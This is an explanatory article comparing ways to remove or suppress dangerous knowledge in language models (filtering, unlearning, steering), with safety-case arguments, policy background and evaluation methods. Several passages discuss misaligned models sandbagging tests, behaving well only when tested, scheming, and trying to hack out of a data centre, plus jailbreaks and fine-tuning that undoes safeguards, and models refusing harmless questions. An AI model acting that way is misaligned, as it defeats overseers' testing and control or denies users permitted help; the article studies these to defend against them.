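# Limiting what AI models can do or steering what they do: data curation, capability removal, unlearning and activation steering compared

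## Limiting ability and steering behaviour: the basic distinction

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. A developer who does not want a model to help anyone build a pathogen can limit what the model is able to do, so that it lacks the necessary knowledge, or leave the knowledge in place and steer the model away from using it. Researchers disagree about which option is safer, what drawbacks each has, and whether the first is achievable.

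### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Large models have many billions of weights, which together store what the model has learned. A prompt enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on, and the last layer produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but activations exist only while the model runs and differ with every input.

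Training sets the weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training software scores the guess with the next-token loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{the text before it})$$

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. The procedure treats dangerous and harmless text the same way. Predicting a virology paper well requires some knowledge of virology, so a model trained on such papers learns some virology.

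Developers call the first and largest round of this process pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, or rewards the model for good answers and penalises bad ones. It costs far less because it starts from weights that already encode most of what the model needs. A developer can rarely afford to pretrain again just to remove some piece of knowledge, while an outsider with a copy of the weights can often afford to fine-tune the model.

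### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model that never helps with bioweapons may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but not do so. Its everyday answers look the same in both cases. Safety researchers therefore distinguish capabilities from propensities, or tendencies. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. They define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

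Capability and tendency call for different measurements. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, measures capability with a test of virology knowledge, on which the model scored 23.8 percent, close to the 22.0 percent of human experts. It measures tendency with a separate assessment of lapses in honesty, where the model's output contradicts what it has learned. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code lists the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities that create risk, and lawlessness among the propensities.

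*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This distinction is poorly suited to questions of misuse, since some of the people who might misuse a model can also train it. It is more useful to say that a model has a capability if some prompt, tool or modest amount of further training can bring it out, whether or not the model normally shows it. The definition is limited to modest training because, with enough data and computing power, a person could teach almost any model almost anything. A capability is therefore only ever absent relative to some amount of effort, and a failed attempt to bring it out is weak evidence that the model lacks it. As *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out, a different prompt might have worked.

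### Suppression and removal

Suppose a library wants to stop people from reading a dangerous book. It can delete the book's catalogue entry or destroy the book. Either way, a visitor who asks for the book at the desk won't get it. But if the library only deleted the entry, someone with a key to the stacks can still find the book.

Deleting the catalogue entry corresponds to suppression, where a capability no longer shows in the model's behaviour but what supports it is still in the weights. Destroying the book corresponds to removal, where the model is about as far from having the capability as a model that never learned it. After removal, the model has no head start in relearning the capability, but it can still relearn it. Someone can buy another copy of the book, and a model that never learned virology can still learn it.

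The comparison fails in one respect, because a neural network does not store each piece of information in a separate place. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a position paper by computer scientists and legal scholars, stress that nobody can locate a single piece of information among a model's weights and delete it like a record in a database. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) illustrates the problem with a very small network that compresses a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs it, so the features have to share space. Suppose further training stops this network from reconstructing feature B but not feature A. The output for B shrinks, but this does not show whether B is gone or whether a small change would let the network detect it again. If A and B lie in opposite directions along a single axis,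 deleting that axis removes both.

Training a model to forget a piece of knowledge can instead add new knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which acquire knowledge during this training that stops the model from displaying the original knowledge but doesn't erase it.

### Four levers, from training data to run time

Developers who want to limit a model's knowledge must define two domains. The forget domain is the knowledge the model should lack, such as methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. The retain domain is the knowledge it should keep, such as the rest of biology. Developers can act on the forget domain at four points in a model's lifecycle.

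Data filtering happens before training. The developer deletes forget-domain documents or tokens from the training data so that the model never sees them.

During training, the developer can try localised removal, which means training the model so that the knowledge to be removed collects in a marked set of weights, and then deleting those weights.

Unlearning changes the weights of an already trained model so that the model loses forget-domain knowledge. Much of its appeal is that it doesn't require a new pretraining run.

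Activation steering does not change a model's weights. It changes the model's activations during the processing of a prompt, to make some behaviour, such as refusing a request, more or less likely.

Filtering, localised removal and unlearning aim to remove capabilities, whereas steering aims to suppress them, but a method may not achieve its aim. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort capability controls into data, learning and system layers. They observe that training a model on examples of good behaviour or on human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities. They consider some data-based and unlearning methods promising for real removal, but cite recent evidence that traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge can remain and re-emerge.

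### Who the lever has to hold against

Whether suppression is good enough depends on who might try to get past it. Most people use a model through a website or an app, where they can only send prompts. Some will try jailbreaking, which means writing prompts to get around the model's safeguards. Suppression may be enough to stop these users if it withstands clever wording. Removal has a different weakness, because users can put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain the difficult steps. A model that no longer knows the recipe but still knows chemistry may be able to help.

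A person who holds the weights is much harder to defend against. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a thief could steal a copy of a closed one. Either could then run the model without the steering software, inspect and edit the activations, or fine-tune on text of their own choosing. Customers of a fine-tuning service fall in between. They never see the weights, but they can have the company retrain the model on their data, and *Erase or Hide?* notes that many providers sell this service. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that even fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring forgotten content back, so the person doing it need not mean any harm.

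The remaining case involves a misaligned model rather than an outside attacker. Such a model has a propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, so a capable one might do something dangerous unasked. It might also sandbag, that is, perform below its capabilities on a test, so that the developer wrongly concludes that a capability is absent. Steering a misaligned model means correcting tendencies that the developer may not have noticed. Removal does not depend on the model's tendencies in the same way, since a model cannot misuse knowledge it does not have, although a model with web access might look up the missing facts. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* argues that tests can reveal capabilities a model might conceal from a human questioner if they use methods that optimise a prompt through the network's internal mathematics.

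### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

The term "unlearning" is disputed. Research on machine unlearning developed largely in response to privacy law. European data protection rules let people demand the deletion of their personal data, and researchers asked what deletion could mean for a model already trained on it. They answered by comparing that model with one trained without the data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out this definition formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part of it to forget, and $R = D \setminus F$ everything else. Let $\Theta_D$ be the model trained on all of $D$, and $\Theta_R$ a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone. Unlearning is exact if

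$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)\big) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R), \qquad \Theta_R \sim \mathrm{Train}(R)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a probability distribution over possible models. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most work asks for an approximation, in which the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance $\tau$:

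$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning. A popular way to measure closeness comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires that for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

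and that the same holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped. Setting $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives back the exact version.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this guarantee. They complain that papers on language models now use it for at least five other things: making certain outputs less likely, scrambling a model's internal representations, overwriting one fact with another, training refusals, and filtering inputs or outputs at run time. In their best example, a developer trains a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission, the model gets better at mathematics in general, and the owner demands that the developer undo this. If the model now refuses the questions in that dataset, it will pass a test that only checks for failure on those questions, but it will still solve new problems better than a model retrained without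 the solutions.

Under this definition, an unlearned model can still give the "forgotten" answer. If the same information appears elsewhere in the training data, the retrained model will give that answer, and a correctly unlearned model should too. A model that refuses every question on the subject therefore departs from this standard.

One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard being hard to meet is no reason to give its name to an easier one, and that researchers can use a stand-in as long as they say what it is. This seems right. They also accept, as a reasonable compromise, keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, as long as each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and evidence.

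The definition fits safety less well than privacy. A person who asks a company to delete their records can point to the records. A developer worried about pathogens has some examples of dangerous text but wants to remove the whole subject, including whatever the model learned from texts that nobody has flagged. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) base their terminology on this difference, but assign the words the other way round. They use "untraining" for matching a model retrained without the listed examples, $\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$, and "unlearning" for matching $\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F^{\text{full}})$, where $F^{\text{full}}$ contains every example of the unwanted concept or behaviour and $F$ is only a sample. If a model learned to recognise circles from hundreds of pictures, untraining two of the pictures changes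 almost nothing, while unlearning circles requires a large change.

This second target is much closer to what a safety team wants, but deciding what belongs in $F^{\text{full}}$ is hard. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice a developer may be unable to specify the set, and that some general abilities may have no natural set at all. Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", a label that Cooper and colleagues question. A high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, yet few developers would want a model without high school chemistry. Careful exclusion can also fail. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained on no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something very like him because its data included people's own holiday photographs.

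Cooper and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot deliver a model that does "everything but X". They remark that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it cannot do much besides make toast. This is a convincing argument against guarantees, but experiments are needed to determine how much dangerous knowledge a developer could remove from a model while keeping it acceptably useful.

In AI safety work, "unlearning" usually refers to the procedure of changing a trained model's weights to make it lose forget-domain knowledge, whether or not it succeeds. The procedure may remove the knowledge or only suppress it, and either could lower the model's score on a list of questions.

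## The argument for limiting what a model can do

Removing a capability is much harder than training a model to refuse, so a developer needs a good reason to attempt it. Siddiqui and colleagues give a detailed one, and other researchers have added arguments about how developers can show that a model is safe and about models with bad intentions of their own. Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

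1. Whether a model should help with a request often depends on who is asking and why. The model usually can't check, so people can pass off harmful requests as harmless ones.
2. A few capabilities could do so much harm that a model should not provide them in any context.
3. Nobody can talk a model into using a capability it lacks, and the model cannot use it on its own initiative either.
4. Developers can remove such capabilities, and show that they have done so, without making the model much less useful.

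If these claims are all true, developers should limit some capabilities directly rather than rely only on the model's good behaviour. The claim about disguised requests is empirical, and successful jailbreaks support it. The claim that some help is never acceptable is partly a value judgement. The third claim is close to true by definition, although a model may regain a missing capability from its prompt or by reasoning. Most of the disagreement is about the claim that removal is feasible, verifiable and affordable, which is also empirical.

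### From context to hard limits

Human intentions and values require different behavior from a model in different situations. An explanation that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal to give elsewhere. An aligned model therefore has to judge the context, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational.

For the worst cases, Siddiqui and colleagues want rules that apply regardless of context. For example, they would prohibit detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever reason the user gives. They call enforcing such rules "capability control" and say it should work under both ordinary and adversarial use.

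Besides removing knowledge, their definition covers filters that screen prompts and answers, and restrictions on the tools a model can use. The argument from context therefore supports hard limits, but not any particular way of enforcing them. A filter that blocks all guidance on enhancing pathogens works whatever excuse the user gives, just as removal would. The case for removal needs the further premise that filters and refusals fail in ways that removal does not.

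Siddiqui and colleagues discuss how each kind of control fails. Controls on training data work only if the developer finds nearly all the text that produces a capability, and a developer who misses too much has to train the model again. Controls that change the weights after pretraining can often work with an incomplete set of examples, but further fine-tuning can reverse them. Controls on the surrounding system can sometimes provide guarantees that no training method can. For instance, software can track which information came from untrusted sources and stop a model from operating a bank account based on it. But these controls can slow the system down, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch them off.

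Since every layer has weaknesses, they recommend combining the layers, which is called defence in depth. They would rely mainly on training data to protect open-weight models, and on system controls to catch a model that works out something dangerous from harmless facts.

Combining safeguards helps more when they fail independently. If each of three safeguards stops 90 percent of attempts and their failures are independent, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But a person who downloads the weights escapes every system control, and a single fine-tuning run might undo both refusal training and unlearning. Most of the remaining protection then has to come from what the model never learned. This is a good reason to keep a capability out of the model in the first place, mainly when attackers can get the weights.

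### "It cannot" and "it will not"

A second argument concerns what a developer can prove. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write safety cases, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In a safety case, the developer argues step by step that the risk from a system is acceptable for a particular use, and backs each claim with evidence. The reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In an illustrative sketch, the developer has to show that the chance of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year.

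*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could use to argue that an AI system is safe, and compares them to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference, which for AI means trusting the judgement of a credible AI adviser).

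An inability argument has to hold even with no restrictions on the model, as if the developer had published the weights. The developer first asks a team of testers to work out how users or the model itself might cause a catastrophe. The testers then design safe substitute tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans could also do. Next they fine-tune the model on the tasks and check that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this fine-tuning would have brought out the capability if it existed, that the model won't acquire it during deployment, and that the testers were about as resourceful as real attackers.

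A trustworthiness argument is even harder to make, because developers can observe good behaviour only in the situations they test. Users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, and rare inputs may trigger behaviour that no test revealed. A misaligned model might also deliberately behave well during testing. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances.

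Ordinary inability arguments stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate them as strong evidence for weak models, but expect a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, to have some dangerous capabilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) similarly predicts that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to rely on trustworthiness instead.

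Removal might let developers keep using inability arguments for longer, since even a capable model could lack the knowledge it needs to cause harm. In an appendix on erasing dangerous facts through data filtering or unlearning, Clymer and colleagues rate this argument as moderately strong at best, because many harmful plans need no special facts. For example, a model could try to persuade people to help it, and erasing the skills behind persuasion might damage its general reasoning. But they think the argument would still apply to very powerful systems, because some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowledge of the target's operating system, however capable the attacker.

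An argument that a model is unable to cause harm has to identify correctly which abilities the harm requires. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would take both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and the model fell short on at least one. Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They approved of arguing from inability, because it avoids the harder problem of proving alignment, but they doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. Software failures have caused major damage without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital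 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The reviewers also pointed out that the case relies on the model lacking some abilities that developers are deliberately building to make their products more useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that tools, memory and accumulated context could give a deployed system stealth that the tested model lacked. It reworks DeepMind's case to rely heavily on oversight and other safeguards, and finds that this makes many objections matter less, even ones that would defeat an argument based on inability alone.

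A developer can defend the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous more easily than the claim that it will not, but only when the developer can say what the dangerous ability consists of. Developers can probably do this more easily for building a pathogen, which takes specific biological knowledge, than for scheming.

### Ignorance as a limit on misaligned models

The same reasoning applies to a model with harmful goals of its own. Bruce W. Lee, a co-author of research on making unlearning more robust, describes safety as a contest between pressures toward catastrophe and pressures away from it. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee writes that if a capability does not exist, "there's nothing to be elicited". A model that secretly wants to infiltrate AI safety research can do less damage if it doesn't know where researchers hold their discussions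 or what their tests look like. It might work these things out, but it would have to reason about them, and the developer could catch it by reading that reasoning, as long as the model writes it in ordinary language.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, describes in more detail what to remove. Some information is very hard to rediscover by thinking. Roger's examples are biology, especially virology, and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. A model without this information would struggle to threaten people with a bioweapon or plan around its developer's countermeasures, even if it could reason without writing anything down.

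Other information is easier for a model to rediscover, including known software vulnerabilities, persuasion strategies, and accounts of how a misaligned AI might gain power. Roger would remove this too, but relies on the developer to monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of rediscovery. Models that need the information, such as those that look for security flaws, would keep it.

Incomplete removal can still be useful, and it can do more to restrain a misaligned model than to stop a person misusing one. Roger imagines a model trying to hack its way out of a data centre when 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it has learned are fake. It cannot tell which ones are real, and trying a fake one would probably expose it. A model under its developer's supervision may therefore get only one attempt, whereas an outside attacker with a copy of the weights could test each vulnerability in private.

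Roger also describes the limits of removal. A model that can help students with hacking competitions will have knowledge that criminals can use too. Removal also doesn't stop a model from learning forbidden information from its prompt or rediscovering it. Roger expects rediscovery to become easier as models improve, and so proposes removal for the first very dangerous and very useful systems, not for superintelligent ones. At the time, Roger's argument was a case for developing better methods, because none of the unlearning techniques that Roger and Aghyad Deeb had tested removed much of the information.

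In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. One form of capability control is "stunting", which can mean restricting the AI's information. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the problem with stunting: a strong AI may infer a lot from very little, and one stunted enough to be safe may not be useful. The guide compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because both give people time to find a better solution. Bostrom thought developers could combine approaches. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same series, quotes the chapter's conclusion that the question is which set of methods best suits the situation.

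Bostrom was mostly thinking about an AI far more intelligent than people. Current proposals are narrower and would remove a model's knowledge of particular subjects while preserving its general intelligence as far as possible.

### How the idea entered policy

By 2025, the AI industry's own guidance included this idea. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop advanced AI, lists "capability limitation" as one of five kinds of protection. The category covers methods that change a model's training or weights so that it lacks knowledge or abilities that could enable harm. It excludes filters, monitoring and training a model to refuse, so the term is much closer in meaning to removal than Siddiqui and colleagues' "capability control" is.

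The Forum describes both unlearning and distillation as exploratory. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and might produce specialised models without dangerous knowledge. The Forum warns, however, that users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. It also reports that developers rely more on protections they add after deployment, because they can implement and assess these more reliably. According to the safety-case argument, inability is easier to defend in principle, but in 2025 companies found it easier to check a filter than to check whether knowledge was gone.

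The question is more pressing for open-weight models, because their developers cannot rely on filters. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition.

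Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good. He was concerned about those that do, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw weights after release. He was particularly worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years.

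Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and names research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The post does not claim that these methods already work, and Amodei would rely on testing to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. Still, if an open release is acceptable only when the model lacks dangerous capabilities, the developer of a highly capable model needs a way to remove them.

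### Two objections

Siddiqui and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that alignment would be enough, because a perfectly aligned model would keep its own harmful capabilities in check. They answer mainly that alignment depends on context, so clever wording can defeat it, and that some capabilities need an absolute prohibition as a backup.

This answer works better against misuse than against misalignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) holds that a system which robustly pursues its developers' intended objectives will remain controllable. If developers could build such a system and know that they had, they would have little reason to limit its knowledge to guard against misalignment. But users can still deceive an aligned model, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that aligned it. The Frontier Model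 Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to do so.

Siddiqui and colleagues also reply that relying on alignment alone could damage a model's performance more than spreading the work over several layers. This reply is less convincing because elsewhere in the paper they conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment, and point to models that refuse harmless questions. If they are right, adding more capability control could make the loss worse. Advocates of steering similarly complain that a model without dangerous biological knowledge may be less help to a vaccine researcher.

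The second objection is that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to take out the dangerous part without harming general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to recover is valuable in itself. Most realistic attackers have limited resources, though one with unlimited resources might still recover it.

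This is a reasonable reply, but it gives up part of the original case. A developer who has only made a capability harder to recover can't claim in a safety case that the model is unable to do something, only that making it able would take at least a certain amount of effort. The reply also doesn't address the harm to general reasoning, which has to be measured. For open-weight models, the protection may last only until someone restores the capability. One well-funded group could do that and publish the new weights, which everyone else could then download for free.

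## How to judge whether a capability is gone

A developer can make a model worse at virology by making it worse at everything, or can push its score on a virology test down to chance while all its knowledge of virology stays in the weights. Distinguishing these cases from real removal takes several measurements, and a method that does well on one may do badly on another. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a study of localised removal by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, lists eight competing objectives for capability control and concludes that no single number captures them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) adds that forgetting should carry over to other ways of expressing the same content.

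Nine criteria cover most of what matters when comparing filtering, localised removal, unlearning and steering:

| Criterion | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Drop in the forget domain | Loss on forget-domain text, or scores on questions about the subject |
| Cost to the retain domain | The same measures on other subjects, above all the nearest neighbour |
| Resistance to rephrased prompts | Scores after changing the wording or format, or adding solved examples |
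| Resistance to retraining | How much fine-tuning brings the capability back |
| Resistance to knowledge in the prompt | Scores with and without a source text that contains the answer |
| Trend with model size | The same measures on a series of larger and larger models |
| Compute cost | Extra computing in training and in use, relative to an untreated model |
| Return to trusted users | Performance once the developer restores the capability, and the cost of restoring it |
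| Outside verification | Which of these measurements someone other than the developer can repeat |

### Forget loss and retain loss

The most direct measure is next-token loss. Forget loss is a model's average loss on forget-domain text it did not see in training, and retain loss is its average loss on retain-domain text. A developer wants a high forget loss and a retain loss close to the untreated model's.

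In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. They measured forget loss on medical articles, and retain loss on biology papers and on papers from unrelated fields. They first used a language model to remove medical documents from the other collections and non-medical documents from the medical one. Otherwise, medical passages among the biology papers would make successful removal look like damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

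Biology is measured separately because it is the subject closest to medicine, so an imprecise method would probably damage it first. Broad averages can hide such damage. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. If a method cut a model's virology score by 30 points and left the other 56 scores unchanged, the average would fall by only about half a point.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study that filtered out text related to biological weapons, reports high school and college biology separately from the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology. It leaves virology and medical genetics out of both scores because they overlap heavily with the knowledge the filtering was meant to remove. This is reasonable, but it means neither score shows how much less useful the model would be to a virology student.

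A small rise in average loss can mask a large rise on technical terms. Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a treated model still predicts well. In sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, the rise in loss was concentrated on a few technical terms. Rathi and Radford also warn that loss favours one of their own methods, which acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. They therefore gave their largest models medical exam questions, and had another model judge those models' answers to common health questions.

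### The compute ratio

A rise in forget loss from 2.0 to 2.6 is hard to interpret on its own. Loss falls quickly early in training and more slowly later, so the same gap can represent very different amounts of learning. Roland and colleagues convert the gap into training time. They find the point in the untreated model's training when its loss matched that of the finished treated model, and call the fraction of the run completed by then the compute ratio.

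To calculate it, they measure the untreated model's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit a curve:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants chosen to fit that domain. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the untreated model reached any particular loss $\ell$:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

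The compute ratio is then

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{treated model's loss})}{L^{-1}(\text{untreated model's final loss})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the treatment had no effect on that domain. One divided by the ratio is the slowdown.

Suppose an untreated model trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.0 on virology text. The treated model finishes with a loss of 2.6, which the untreated model reached at step 2,000, after 2 percent of its training. The compute ratio is therefore 2,000 / 100,000 = 0.02, a 50-fold slowdown.

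Suppose a larger untreated model finishes at a loss of 1.7 and its treated counterpart at 2.4, which the untreated model reached after 1 percent of its training. The ratio is then 0.01, so removal looks twice as thorough. But 2.4 is lower than the smaller treated model's 2.6, so the larger treated model predicts virology text better and may well know more virology. Roland and colleagues attach this caveat to their results in a blog post about their study. The caveat matters for misuse because an attacker cares how much the model knows, not how much more an untreated version would have known.

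A model that was never trained on a subject still has a ratio above zero, because it learns grammar and general knowledge from the rest of its training data. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them. A fair test therefore compares the model after removal with one that never saw the forget domain.

The ratio also lets researchers compare models of different sizes. They test removal on small models, with up to 1.8 billion weights in Rathi and Radford's study and 5 billion in Roland and colleagues', and a method that works on these may work less well on larger ones. Roland and colleagues found the encouraging trend that results improved as models grew, but they have not verified that it continues at the size of leading commercial models.

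### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge relies on a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

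Publishing questions about dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the public questions cover its precursors, related topics and components instead. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a question can cover one of these parts. Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions were a good substitute by using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

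Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That is plausible for an untreated model, but much less so for a treated one, because the treatment may only have suppressed the knowledge. The score depends only on which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that always picks A will score about 25 percent if the correct answers are spread evenly, regardless of the knowledge it contains.

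A chance-level score can also hide some surviving knowledge. On 1,273 questions, a model that guesses every answer will score within about 2.4 points of 25 percent in 95 out of 100 tests. A model that knew 3 percent of the answers (38 questions) and guessed the rest would average about 27 percent, which is inside that range.

The benchmark can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. They also showed three language models only the answer options, and all three picked the right answer for 405 questions. Removing those questions left a more robust set of 868.

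They also used a version of the test that shows the model no options. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. This makes it harder to succeed by comparing the options, but 197 questions make no sense in this form, for instance because one option is "Both A and C".

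### Changing what is in the prompt

A treated model may fail a question in one form but answer it in another. Researchers therefore reword or translate questions, or use software to search for text that draws out the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also placed 16 solved questions before the test question. If any of these changes restores the score, the treatment only suppressed the knowledge. The added text must not reveal the answer, because the model could then take it from the prompt without having retained the knowledge.

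A separate question is whether a model can use forget-domain knowledge that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones an expert could answer from memory, but a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The treated model sees only the question in the closed-book version and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

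A model can do badly on the closed-book version and well on the open-book one even if removal fully succeeded. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the study, points out that the open-book version represents a perfect search tool, with no misleading or conflicting documents. Real searches can return both. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with such a tool could look up the facts without the model, so the model may add little. The model could still explain the difficult steps.

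### Retraining and tokens to parity

The simplest retraining test is to fine-tune the treated model on forget-domain text until it performs as well as the untreated one. The number of tokens this takes is called tokens to parity. For each model, Rathi and Radford use the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that reaches parity in the fewest steps, so that a poorly chosen rate doesn't make a treatment look stronger than it is. An attacker who needs only part of the knowledge could stop before parity.

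The number of fine-tuning steps or tokens needed to restore knowledge is hard to interpret without a reference point. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) observes that this number alone does not show whether fine-tuning uncovered the knowledge or taught it again. The natural reference is a model that never saw the forget domain. If that model needs 100 million tokens to learn the domain and an unlearned model needs 10 million, the unlearned model kept a large head start. Researchers can afford to train such a reference model only at small scale.

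Other studies fix the amount of fine-tuning and measure how much of the capability returns. Roland and colleagues use about half a million tokens, which they describe as modelling a limited adversary. Because the amount is the same for every model size, it is a smaller share of the training data for larger models, which could account for part of any improvement in resistance with size.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. In the earlier tests they reviewed, the maximum ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and one test used only two different examples. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little without the amount of fine-tuning. EleutherAI calls its filtered models tamper-resistant because they still score below the untreated model after this much fine-tuning. It does not expect them to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good data.

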